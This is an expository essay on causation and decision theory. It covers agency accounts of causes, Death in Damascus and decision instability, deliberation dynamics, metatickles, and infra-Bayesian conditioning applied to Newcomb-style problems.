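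Price accepts that a naive agency theory gets this case wrong, but he thinks colour offers a model for correcting it. In a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, a man in a tie shop learns to allow for unusual lighting when he judges colours. Similarly, people begin by trusting their own voluntary actions as a guide to what causes what, and later learn the exceptions. Their actions are usually a good guide. For example, someone who flips a switch in a strange house and sees a light go on is probably right about what the switch does.

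The experimenter could discover her mistake by acting again. If she gives every patient a pill and decides only which pills contain the drug, recovery no longer varies with her decision. But to explain why the second trial is better, she has to say that it blocks a route from her action to recovery that bypasses the drug, which is Woodward's notion. So Price may be right that people first recognise causes by acting, but the standard they use to correct themselves is already causal.

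### A learning machine

If agency matters but being human does not, one could try to describe the agent's standpoint in physical terms. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel 2020) does this with a machine called a causal agent. The machine has sensors, actuators (parts that act on its surroundings), a memory that stores records of both, and a component that learns how the records are related. It runs on a source of low-entropy energy. The world does work on the sensors, while the actuators do work on the world, so observing and acting differ physically before the machine has learned anything.

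In their example, the machine fires particles at a small energy barrier:

1. At first, half of the particles have too little energy to cross the barrier, and these come back. The other half cross it and never return.
2. The memory stores a 1 for each low-energy shot and a 0 for each high-energy shot. It also stores a 1 when a particle comes back and a 0 when none does.
3. The learning component gets a reward for each particle that returns. It learns that low-energy shots come back, and the machine starts to fire almost nothing else.

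An observer who cannot read the records sees a source that heats a distant absorber and later heats it more slowly. Milburn and Shrapnel say that this observer needs only thermodynamics, not causes. They conclude that causal relations are relations among the records inside the machine and are objective from its internal perspective.

The example shows how something with no human purposes could come to treat one variable as a means to another, but the conclusion about causation is harder to accept. The outside observer finds no causes partly because Milburn and Shrapnel stipulate that he can't see the records. An engineer who could see them would find the same connection between energy and return. Two of these machines would store different records, since their early shots are random, but they would still learn the same thing about the barrier, which suggests that they are learning a fact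 about the barrier itself.

### Deliberation without perspectives

Fernandes agrees with Price that one should understand causation through deliberation, but she thinks that causal relations are as objective as evidence. On her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in *proper*, deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when it meets three conditions:

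- The agent's deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
- Her evidence leaves open which option she will decide on.
- Her evidence leaves open whether the thing that she is aiming at obtains.

Suppose Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision to take it is then evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Fernandes considers what would happen if Tamsin decided to take the umbrella *in order that* it should be raining. If she has already looked outside, her evidence settles whether it is raining, and her deliberation is not proper. If she hasn't looked, her decision has no connection with the weather, so it isn't evidence of rain for her or for her housemate. The result therefore doesn't depend on taking up her point of view. Her decision is still good evidence that she will stay dry, so taking the umbrella does cause her to stay dry.

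The account leaves open what causation is, and someone who thinks causation is a basic feature of the world could accept it. It is meant to explain why causes matter to people. Those who know what causes what can make decisions that are good evidence of the outcomes they want. Fernandes complains that Woodward defines interventions precisely without showing why agents should care about them.

She also traces the direction of causation to physics. People remember their past decisions but have nothing like memories of their future ones, so they can be uncertain about a decision only before they make it, which is why they deliberate before deciding. The difference in memory may come from the very low entropy of the early universe, as the philosopher David Albert has argued.

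To apply her account to earthquakes, Fernandes imagines an agent with no physical effects whose decision would settle whether the earthquake happens. If earlier events already settle it, we have to break the evidential links between the earthquake and its past while keeping the links to its future. She admits that this may look artificial. It is also very close to deleting the arrows into a variable in a causal graph, so in these cases her account seems to rely on the kind of intervention whose importance it was meant to explain.

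Newcomb's problem raises a further difficulty. If the predictor is infallible, an agent's choice may match the forecast without any craving or other state of mind she could have noticed beforehand. Her deliberation can then be proper, and her deciding to take one box for the sake of the million is good evidence that the million is there. Fernandes's definition then implies that her choice causes the predictor to have put it there. Fernandes replies that her account only has to rule out backwards causation in realistic cases, and that this case plausibly does involve it.

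If she is right, causal decision theory recommends one box when the predictor is infallible. Most causal theorists would reject the definition instead, arguing that nothing anyone does now can affect what is already in the box. But Price and Fernandes are trying to explain why people believe this about the past, and their explanations rely on what a deliberating agent can know or what her decisions are evidence of. A causal theorist who wants to take both boxes needs another reason to think the past does not depend on the choice.

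## What happens when expecting a choice changes which choice is best?

In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours taking both boxes by 1,000 dollars, whatever the agent expects herself to do. An agent's expectations matter more in an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment in his book was for Aleppo.

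Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and that the traveller knows this. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, calls the traveller Tereza and makes the journey slightly costly. In the version used here, Death waits in the city where he predicted Tereza would be, and he is right 90 per cent of the time, both about people who stay and about people who go. Survival is worth 100 to her, and going to Aleppo costs her 10. Let p be her credence that she will go. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, and CDT values her options as follows:

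Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 10 = 80 − 80p

Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 10 + 80p

If Tereza is sure that she will stay, going is worth 80 and staying only 10. If she is sure that she will go, going is worth 0 and staying is worth 90. Each city looks worse as she grows surer that she will be in it, and the two are equal, at 45 each, when p = 70/160 = 0.4375. Philosophers call this decision instability. (It arises only if a deliberating agent can have act credences, which some philosophers deny.)

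EDT doesn't use p. Tereza has a 10 per cent chance of surviving in either city. Staying is therefore worth 10 and going is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so under EDT she should stay.

### Would she stand by her choice?

Richard Jeffrey, who set out the evidential theory, later proposed that an agent should rely on the credences and desires she will have at the end of deliberation, not those she starts with. This led to the idea of ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if, supposing that the agent has settled on it, no other option looks better to her. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has settled on one box is 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Holding that credence fixed, she expects another 1,000 dollars from taking both boxes. So taking one box isn't ratifiable but taking both is, and an evidential theorist who requires ratifiability can recommend two boxes.

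Tereza has no ratifiable option. If she settles on Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 90, and if she settles on Damascus, Aleppo looks better by 70. Khan says that Gibbard and Harper thought this was the correct result. It is a fair description of her situation, but she will still end up in one of the two cities tomorrow, even though neither option is ratifiable.

### Deliberating in steps

In a 1982 article and then in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps learning from what she is inclined to do. Tereza starts with some value of p, works out where Death probably is, and sees that one city is better. Since she expects to do what seems best, she has a reason to change p. The new p is new evidence about where Death is, so she compares the cities again.

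Skyrms requires the rule for changing p to "seek the good". This means that she becomes more confident of taking an option only if it looks better than the status quo, which is the average value of her options weighted by her credences that she will take them. One such rule is the Nash map, which the online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008) uses. The covetability of an option, Cov, is the amount by which its value exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. Then

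new P(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all the covetabilities)

where k is a constant that sets how slowly she changes her mind. Let k be 100, and suppose that Tereza's first thought, like the man's in the story, is to run, so that p = 0.9:

1. Going is worth 80 − 72 = 8, and staying is worth 10 + 72 = 82.
2. The status quo is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 82 = 15.4.
3. Going is worth less than that, so its covetability is 0. The covetability of staying is 82 − 15.4 = 66.6.
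4. The new p is (100 × 0.9 + 0) / (100 + 66.6) = 0.540.

She then repeats these steps with the new p.

| Step | p | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 8.0 | 82.0 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 36.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 40.3 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 42.1 | 47.9 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 43.1 | 46.9 |
| Limit | 0.4375 | 45 | 45 |

If she had started at 0.1, the same rule would have taken her up to 0.394, then 0.419, and on towards the same limit.

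The rule may seem arbitrary, since nothing in Tereza's beliefs or values requires k to be 100. If k is 10, she overreacts. She drops from 0.9 to 0.12, jumps back to 0.84, and ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.83 forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, accepts that step-by-step deliberation can oscillate. But he notes that in Death in Damascus any continuous rule that seeks the good leads to the resting point, and that step-by-step rules can too if the agent's adjustments shrink over time. So in this problem the choice of rule mostly affects how she gets to the resting point, not where it is.

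In other problems, Tereza's choice depends on which way she initially leans. If a rescuer, rather than Death, waits in the predicted city, and she survives only if they meet, then going is worth 80p and staying is worth 90 − 80p. If p starts above 0.5625, she becomes ever surer that she will go, and if it starts below, ever surer that she will stay. Her initial leaning seems as arbitrary as the value of k. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, study a related difficulty, structural instability, in which a decision problem leaves some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined. They use it to answer an argument against CDT by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden.

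### What is a leaning of 0.4375?

The resting point could be a mixed act, in which Tereza lets a chance device send her to Aleppo with probability 0.4375. Khan points out that she could ratify only a mixed act of this kind. But she may not have such a device, and the philosopher Paul Weirich imagined a Death who would notice if she used one and would find her wherever she went.

Without a device, the resting point looks like a state of indecision. *Dicing with death* observes that some mechanism other than deliberation must then break the tie. On Armendt's account, Tereza simply picks, as people do between equally good things. But a shopper who picks one of two identical tins doesn't then prefer the other. If Tereza picks Aleppo and notices on the road that she is nearly certain to arrive, she will wish she had stayed. So she will keep to her pick only if she stops reconsidering or it is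 too late to turn back.

Schwarz suggests taking states of indecision less seriously. On this view, 0.4375 is just the credence Tereza should have about what she will do, and she doesn't need to be in a special state of intention that a chance process resolves. Schwarz attributes this view to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who argued in 2008 for a deliberational version of decision theory. Arntzenius's guiding idea was that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and a deliberator at the resting point sees nothing better she could have done. Khan, however, reads Arntzenius as prescribing the mixed act.

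If the resting point is only a credence, it doesn't determine which city Tereza should go to. It also fits poorly with the learning account, according to which Tereza should come to know through deliberation which option she will take. She has finished deliberating, but her credence is still 0.4375 for Aleppo and 0.5625 for Damascus. She learns which city she will go to only when she picks one, and she doesn't pick it for reasons that favor it over the other. A defender of the account could say that she hasn't decided until she picks, but then the last step of a decision needn't be deliberation.

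Tereza's actual expectation at the resting point is about 5.6 (0.5625 × 10 + 0.4375 × 0), far below 45, because she knows that only a tenth of the people in her position survive, whichever city they choose. CDT arrives at 45 by holding her credence about Death's location fixed while varying her action. It therefore gives considerable weight to her going to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus, although she thinks this rarely happens to people who go to Aleppo.

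The online essay *Death in Damascus* exploits the difference by adding a ticket that pays 11 dollars if the traveller survives, and uses it to take money from a causal agent who ignores her own leaning. With the numbers used here, even an agent at the resting point is vulnerable. Before she commits to a city, either one seems to offer her a roughly even chance of survival, so she would pay 4 dollars for the ticket. Once she commits, she puts her chance at 10 per cent and would sell the ticket for 1.10 dollars.

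In a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, discussed in *Dicing with death*, the traveller can let a coin choose the city. Death cannot predict the coin, and using it costs 1. Tereza would then survive half the time, and tossing would be worth 50 − 5 − 1 = 44. CDT never recommends tossing. The values of the two cities always add up to 90, so the better one is worth at least 45, which is more than 44, and at the resting point she is certain that she won't toss. EDT recommends tossing, since 44 is more than 10. A causal theorist can correctly reply that, wherever Death is, one of the cities would serve her better than the coin. But she has no good way of finding out which one, so the coin seems worth what it costs.

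### Mary and the lesion

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan used decision instability to argue that CDT is false. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing him is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She has trained well and doesn't expect to shoot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss.

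Egan gives no probabilities, so suppose that Mary's credence that a shot would hit is 0.3 conditional on her shooting and 0.8 conditional on her not shooting. If s is her credence that she will shoot, then her credence that a shot would hit is 0.8 − 0.5s, and shooting is worth 6 − 10s. Shooting is worth 5 at s = 0.1, so CDT endorses it, but its worth falls to −4 at s = 1. Egan thinks it is clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, because she confidently expects shooting to cause the worse outcome.

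Joyce answered in 2012 that an agent should choose only after using all the information available to her, including what she learns by deliberating. The value of 5 doesn't reflect that Mary is now drawn to shooting. As she accounts for this, s rises and the value of shooting falls, until at s = 0.6 shooting is worth 0 and deliberation reaches equilibrium. The options are then tied, so CDT doesn't recommend shooting. Armendt replies more simply that CDT endorses shooting given Mary's first beliefs and refraining once she expects to shoot, and that Egan is wrong to hold the theory to its first endorsement after her beliefs have changed. Unlike Joyce, Armendt allows a rational agent to stop deliberating early if she has to.

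Joyce's reply removes the recommendation to shoot but leaves shooting permissible. Egan, however, says he and the people he asked found it clear that Mary should refrain. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the risky option in such cases only if we assume the agent is risk-neutral. That might help with Mary's case, since refraining is safe and shooting is a gamble, but Tereza gambles with her life in either city. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions.

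Other philosophers look for a theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up her mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory of this sort can keep Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which says roughly that if someone would prefer an option whether she learned that a claim was true or that it was false, she should prefer it already. The principle is hard to give up, so stable theories have a drawback too.

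### Would knowing herself help Tereza?

Eells's argument that self-knowledge leads EDT to two boxes relies on what he called a metatickle. This is a proposition T that describes the agent's beliefs and desires, and it does the job of the craving in the tickle defence even when she feels no craving. Given T, the state S and the act A are independent:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, complains that Eells and Jeffrey never properly explained how an agent comes to know T. When Skyrms modelled the process, the correlation between act and forecast faded only as the agent became certain what she would do. An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem may then grow increasingly confident that she will take one box until, just short of certainty, the correlation is so weak that she values both options equally. She stays at that point,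 still uncertain what she will do and, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger's remedy is to let the correlation fade as deliberation goes on, whichever way the agent is leaning. In this "independence dynamics", her credences that the million is there given one box and given two boxes move towards each other, and once equal they stay equal. EDT favours one box only while they differ by more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. In the version used earlier they start 0.98 apart, so she may lean towards one box at first. Once the gap falls below 0.001, she starts to lean towards two boxes and ends up certain that she will take both, and EDT then agrees with CDT.

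Khan tests whether they also agree in Death in Damascus. Let x be Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y her credence that he is there if she goes. According to EDT, staying is worth 100x and going is worth 90 − 100y, so staying is better whenever x + y is more than 0.9. EDT's verdict here depends on the sum of the two credences, which the independence dynamics can leave unchanged, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on the difference between two credences, which the dynamics has to shrink.

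Khan thinks it most plausible that x and y move towards each other at the same speed. Tereza starts with x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, and both end at 0.5. Staying is worth 10 against 0 at the start and 50 against 40 at the end, so it is better by 10 throughout and she becomes certain that she will stay. If Death were right about only 75 per cent of those who go, then x + y would be 0.85, and she would become certain that she will go. In neither case does she settle into the undecided state of a causal deliberator. If x and y move at different speeds, she can end with p at 0.4375, but only if both credences reach 0.45 exactly when p has that value. Khan considers this forced. (With survival worth 10, a cost of 1 and 99 per cent accuracy, Khan gives the causal resting point as 0.474. The calculation used above gives about 0.449, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

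The comparison is slightly unfair to EDT, because only the evidential agent gains self-knowledge. Huttegger notes that a sophisticated causal agent has metatickles too. If Tereza followed CDT and her credences moved in the same way, she would also come to think Death equally likely to be in either city, and she would stay. The two theories would then agree, but they would not agree on 0.4375.

But it would be odd for her to be certain that she will stay and still give herself an even chance, when Death finds nine in ten of the people who stay. Huttegger shows how to avoid a similar oddity in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can also become certain that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, and she still prefers both. But if Tereza, certain that she will stay, became convinced that Death was in Damascus whatever she did, Aleppo would look better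 again. Huttegger's solution, which is harmless in Newcomb's problem, would therefore make her decision unstable again.

### Can she see her own leaning?

David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that any decision theory is hard to follow without access to its inputs, and that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's points that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without access to them, and that this access may be unconscious.

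Huttegger allows one exception. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, her choice can remain evidence about the forecast however long she deliberates. He says such an agent doesn't regard herself as acting with "integrity", meaning purely on her credences, her values and the rule she accepts. This position may be unusual for most agents, but it seems natural for Tereza, because Death wrote down her city weeks before she began to deliberate and he is nearly always right.

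In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that nobody has perfect access to her own credences, since no one can feel the difference between 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. Errors that small hardly matter to Tereza. Even mistaking p = 0.43 for p = 0.45 would matter little, because going is better by only 1.2 at 0.43 and staying is better by only 2 at 0.45. But if p is really 0.6 and she takes it to be 0.3, she will think going is better by 22 when staying is better by 26.

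Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of both decision theories, which evaluate options using the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, values and options, even if she can't tell what those are. They apply the idea to another of Egan's cases, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. In their version, he is also unsure whether he wants all psychopaths dead. If he does, then given that desire he is probably a psychopath and shouldn't press. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press. He can therefore work out that he shouldn't press without knowing whether he has the desire.

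Decision theorists usually want to give advice from the agent's own point of view, but an agent may be unable to see why such a theory recommends what it does. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same problem, since their advice also depends on credences she may misjudge. If so, an observer who could measure Tereza's leaning more accurately than she can would also be a better judge of which city CDT recommends to her.

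## How is a model of the world that contains the agent turned into one it can choose with?

The woman in the stuffy room had credence 0.3 that she would open the window, and credence 0.27 that she would open it and the room would get cooler. Suppose she also has credence 0.14 that she will leave it shut and the room will get cooler anyway. Her neighbour could have exactly the same credences. These credences cover everything that might happen, including what she does, but they don't take an action as input and give its result as output. To choose, she needs a model that does.

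Infra-Bayesianism gives a general method for turning a model of the world that contains the agent into one the agent can choose with. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed this theory of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards which actions to take (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*). Kosoy explained to the podcaster Filan (2021) why an agent inside the world cannot have a perfect model of itself. The theory therefore lets an agent's hypotheses leave the probabilities of some things in the world unspecified, including facts about the agent.

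### Four kinds of hypothesis

A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input. A third-person hypothesis has no such input, so the agent can use it only by conditioning on what she does. Either kind can be static, giving probabilities to whole histories at once, or dynamic, consisting of a starting state and a rule for what happens next.

In this example, the woman decides about the window once every ten minutes, with the same probabilities each time. Her possible actions are "open" and "shut", and the possible outcomes are "cool" and "warm".

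| | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Open and cool 0.27, open and warm 0.03, shut and cool 0.14, shut and warm 0.56 | If the input is "open": cool 0.9, warm 0.1. If it is "shut": cool 0.2, warm 0.8 |
| Dynamic | The room starts warm. In each period she opens the window with probability 0.3, and the room is then cool with probability 0.9 if it is open and 0.2 if it is shut | The room starts warm. In each period the rule takes her action as an input and gives 0.9 for cool if it is "open" and 0.2 if it is "shut" |

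The static entries cover a single period. Over two periods there are sixteen histories, and the static third-person hypothesis gives each a probability. For "open, cool, shut, warm" this is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.15. The static first-person hypothesis takes a whole policy as input, such as "open at first, then shut the window if the room is cool and leave it open if not". Given that policy, the same history has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The dynamic hypotheses need no new entries because the same rule applies in both periods.

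Let A be the set of actions, O the observations, S the states of the world and Π the policies, and let Δ(X) stand for the probability distributions over X. In the ordinary theory of probability, the four kinds are then:

- static third-person: a member of Δ(S), where each state is a complete history of the world
- static first-person: a function from Π to distributions over sequences of actions and observations
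- dynamic third-person: a starting distribution in Δ(S) and a rule S → Δ(S)
- dynamic first-person: a starting distribution in Δ(S) and a rule S × A → Δ(O × S)

The last of these is the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The third has a rule for how the world changes, but it doesn't represent actions separately.

### Translating in both directions

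She turns the static third-person hypothesis into the first-person one by conditioning on each policy and reading off the history. With one period, this takes only division. The chance of a cool room is 0.9 if she opens the window, as before, and 0.14/0.7 = 0.2 if she leaves it shut.

Going back from the first-person hypothesis to a model that includes her is harder. The hypothesis specifies what follows from each action but not how likely she is to take it, so in ordinary probability theory she would have to get the 0.3 from somewhere. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require the number. It represents complete uncertainty about her choice with a *set* of distributions, which contains one in which she certainly opens the window, one in which she certainly leaves it shut, and every mixture of the two. The resulting model describes the whole world, including her, and still represents her as free because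 it doesn't predict what she will do.

The result contains no act credences, which is what Spohn and Levi also wanted from a model of a present decision. As they accepted, this leaves gaps in other credences too. She no longer has a single credence that the room will be cool, only a range from 0.2 to 0.9. Hájek complained that such gaps leave expected values undefined, but infra-Bayesianism uses the lower end of the range.

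If she turns the table's third-person hypothesis into a first-person one and then back again, the 0.3 disappears. She gets the original hypothesis back only if it contained complete uncertainty about her policy. So a third-person hypothesis corresponds exactly to a first-person one only when it amounts to a list of counterfactuals, one for each policy, with no information about which one is actual.

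Dynamic hypotheses are converted in the same way. To turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one, she runs the rule for one step, conditions on her action and reads off the observation. To go the other way, she feeds the rule complete uncertainty about her next action. She can also turn a dynamic hypothesis into a static one by running its rule repeatedly. The reverse is harder, because what happens later may depend on more than the present state of the room. One solution is to hide an entire history, called a destiny, in the starting state and let the rule reveal it one step at a time.

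But a first-person rule has to accept any action. If the destiny is "open, cool" and she leaves the window shut, it doesn't specify what she observes next.

### Actions with probability zero

The same gap appears in the static case. Suppose her third-person hypothesis gives probability 1 to her leaving the window shut. The probability of a cool room given that she opens it is then 0/0, which is undefined. The hypothesis may still be a good forecast, and the neighbour can go on using it, but she cannot learn from it what opening the window would do. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes EDT as ill-posed when it has to condition on an event of probability zero.

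Giving an action a very small probability can be worse than giving it zero, because the agent can then divide by that probability to work out what to expect from the action, and the answer may be misleading. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. Very occasionally a cosmic ray hits the agent and reverses its decision, and the damage makes the outcome worth 0. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only because of a ray. Conditional on going right, it expects 0. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore goes left, as it expected to, although going right is better.

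### Conditioning without dividing

Infra-Bayesianism deals with both cases by changing how an agent conditions. The agent has a set of probability distributions and cannot say how likely each is to be right, which is often called Knightian uncertainty. With all values on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent judges an option by the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives.

Ordinary conditioning discards the histories in which the condition is false, then divides by the condition's probability. With a single distribution and a single observation, the division can be skipped, because it multiplies every expected value by the same factor. With a set of distributions, the worst case depends on the value assigned to the discarded histories. Suppose two distributions gave an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the event occurs. If the discarded histories count as value 0, the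 first distribution can give an expected value of at most 0.2, so the worst case is usually the distribution that predicted the event badly. If they count as value 1, the first distribution guarantees at least 0.8 and the second only 0.2, so the worst case is usually the distribution that predicted the event well, which seems much more sensible.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore gives value 1 to the part that an agent rules out by acting. (For ordinary observations, it fills in the value the agent really expected in the discarded histories, so that its later choices agree with its earlier plans.) If P(a) is the probability of action a in one distribution, and V(a) is the expected value given a, then the action's score in that distribution is

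P(a) × V(a) + (1 − P(a)) × 1 = 1 − P(a) × (1 − V(a))

The score is 1 minus the product of the action's probability and the amount by which its value falls short of the best possible value. When P(a) is 0, the score is 1, even though V(a) is then undefined. If the agent has a set of distributions, it uses the lowest score across them.

Let a cool room be worth 0.8 to the woman and a warm one 0.3. Opening the window is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and leaving it shut is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

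| Her model's credence that she opens the window | Score for opening | Score for leaving it shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.925 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Any credence from 0 to 1 (complete uncertainty) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

In the first four rows, the model is a single distribution, and she is drawn to whichever option she was confident she would not take. If her credence that she will open the window is above 0.706, leaving it shut scores higher, although it is plainly the worse option. Tereza's choice between Aleppo and Damascus was unstable because Death had forecast it. Here there is no predictor, and the instability comes only from the method of conditioning.

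The last row removes it. The set contains a distribution in which she certainly opens the window, which gives the lowest score for opening, 0.75. The distributions in which she probably doesn't open it give higher scores, so they don't affect the result. She therefore learns about each action from the part of the model that predicts she will take it. The scores are the values of the first-person hypothesis, and she opens the window.

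In the cosmic ray problem, the choice also depends on what goes into the set:

| What the model contains | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left without a ray 0.999, right because of a ray 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left without a ray, or certainly right with one | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: the agent decides on left, or decides on right, and a ray reverses either decision with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

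With the first model, the agent goes right, which is the better path, but for a bad reason. Nearly all of the 0.999 score comes from the agent's confidence that it will not go right, and the score would be the same if the path led off a cliff. The second model describes a world in which going right causes the ray, so the agent correctly goes left. The third model, which is closest to the story, gives the right answer for the right reason.

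### Nirvana and Newcomb's problem

The rule about value 1 began as a trick for representing predictors. It lets one model Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor using only environments that respond to what the agent does. One writes a separate environment for each forecast and sends any agent who contradicts the forecast to an imaginary state of maximal reward, called Nirvana.

| Forecast built into the environment | Take one box | Take both boxes |
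|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it assumes the worst. Nirvana is never the worst outcome, so the agent reasons as if the forecast were always correct and takes one box.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gets the same result without an imaginary state. It allows the probabilities of the outcomes to add up to less than 1 and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent tries to keep its losses low, and a contradiction adds no loss. If the agent takes both boxes after a forecast that it would take one, the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 0.

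A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks just like evidential decision theory (EDT) with credence 0 in every world where the predictor is wrong, and that Nirvana only disguises the resemblance. That seems correct for Newcomb's problem, but not for the termite letter. Under EDT, a woman who has received the letter should pay, whereas in the infra-Bayesian model she should refuse. The recommendations also differ when a predictor asks for 100 dollars if a coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, gives 10,000 dollars to people who would have paid. The infra-Bayesian model favours paying, while EDT and CDT both favour refusing once the coin has landed.

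But these differences arise because the infra-Bayesian agent compares policies from a point before the letter or the coin toss. Someone who used ordinary probabilities and conditioned on policies at that point would also refuse the first request and agree to the second. So the commenter has a point about Nirvana, whose main contribution is to let the agent do the calculation without any credence about its own policy, and so without dividing by zero.

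### A predictor who is never caught

The method fails for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. Someone who would leave the thousand behind on seeing the second box full gets the million. In the infra-Bayesian model, however, his worst case is that the predictor has wrongly forecast that he would take both boxes. The second box is then empty, so he takes the thousand, and nothing he does contradicts the forecast because he never sees the box full. Someone who would take both has the same worst case, so the model gives no reason to prefer either policy.

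*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* traces the failure to a violation of pseudocausality, the condition that, roughly, what happens to an agent must not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. The original Newcomb problem and the termite letter meet this condition. The transparent boxes also meet it if the predictor sometimes mistakenly fills the box for people who would take both. Suppose she does this 1 per cent of the time and the game is repeated. The chance that a false forecast goes uncontradicted for 500 rounds, because the agent never sees a full box, is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Over enough rounds, a false forecast is no longer the worst case, and the best policy is to leave the thousand behind.

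One can also represent the perfect predictor by putting the agent's policy into the state of the world and conditioning on it before anything happens. This excludes any destiny that goes with the wrong policy, whether or not the agent ever gets to contradict it. The approach handles any way the world might depend on a policy, but it makes the problem of small probabilities worse. The woman at the window has only two actions, but she has eight policies over two periods and vastly more over ten. A single distribution has to give most of them tiny probabilities, and would make nearly all of them look wonderful. So this approach needs a set of distributions that includes, for every policy, one in which the agent probably has that policy.

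### Is the maximal value principled?

Nirvana and its maximal value follow from the natural way of conditioning on an action, so they don't have to be added by hand. The agent conditions on an action by ruling out every history in which it does something else. If a distribution is certain that the agent does something else, no histories remain. The worst case over an empty set is the highest value on the scale, for the same reason that any claim about everyone in an empty room is true. A similar rule, to do what one has proved one will not do, appears in theories of agents that reason by proof.

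However, the reason depends on the worst-case rule. An agent that averaged over the environments in the Newcomb table would try to reach Nirvana. An agent that assumed the best would take one box only under the opposite convention, in which contradicting a forecast leads to an infinitely bad outcome. Both conventions make the agent ignore cases where it contradicts the forecast, and the infinite values have no further meaning.

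The size of the number matters too when the model is a single distribution. If contradictions were worth 10 to the woman instead of 1, with the room worth the same as before, she would switch from opening the window to leaving it shut at a credence of about 0.51 instead of 0.706. With larger and larger values she ends up simply doing whatever she thinks less likely. (A larger value does have a use, since it lets the model represent more problems of the transparent kind, in which an agent rarely gets the chance to expose a false forecast.)

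She also never receives the reward. If she opens the window because she was certain she wouldn't, she gets a room worth 0.75 on average and finds out her model was wrong. It therefore seems best to treat the maximal value as a rule about which hypotheses to take into account. A hypothesis that is certain she won't open the window contains no information about what would happen if she did, so it should not count against opening it. It shouldn't count in favour either, but on its own it does. For example, somebody who is sure, for excellent reasons, that she will never press a button that blows up the building would have a reason to press it.

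An agent with several hypotheses is safer. Suppose she gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that she certainly won't press the button, and 0.9 to one that leaves her choice open and predicts a disaster worth 0 if she presses it. If the first hypothesis gives pressing a value of 1, then pressing scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and almost any other option is better.

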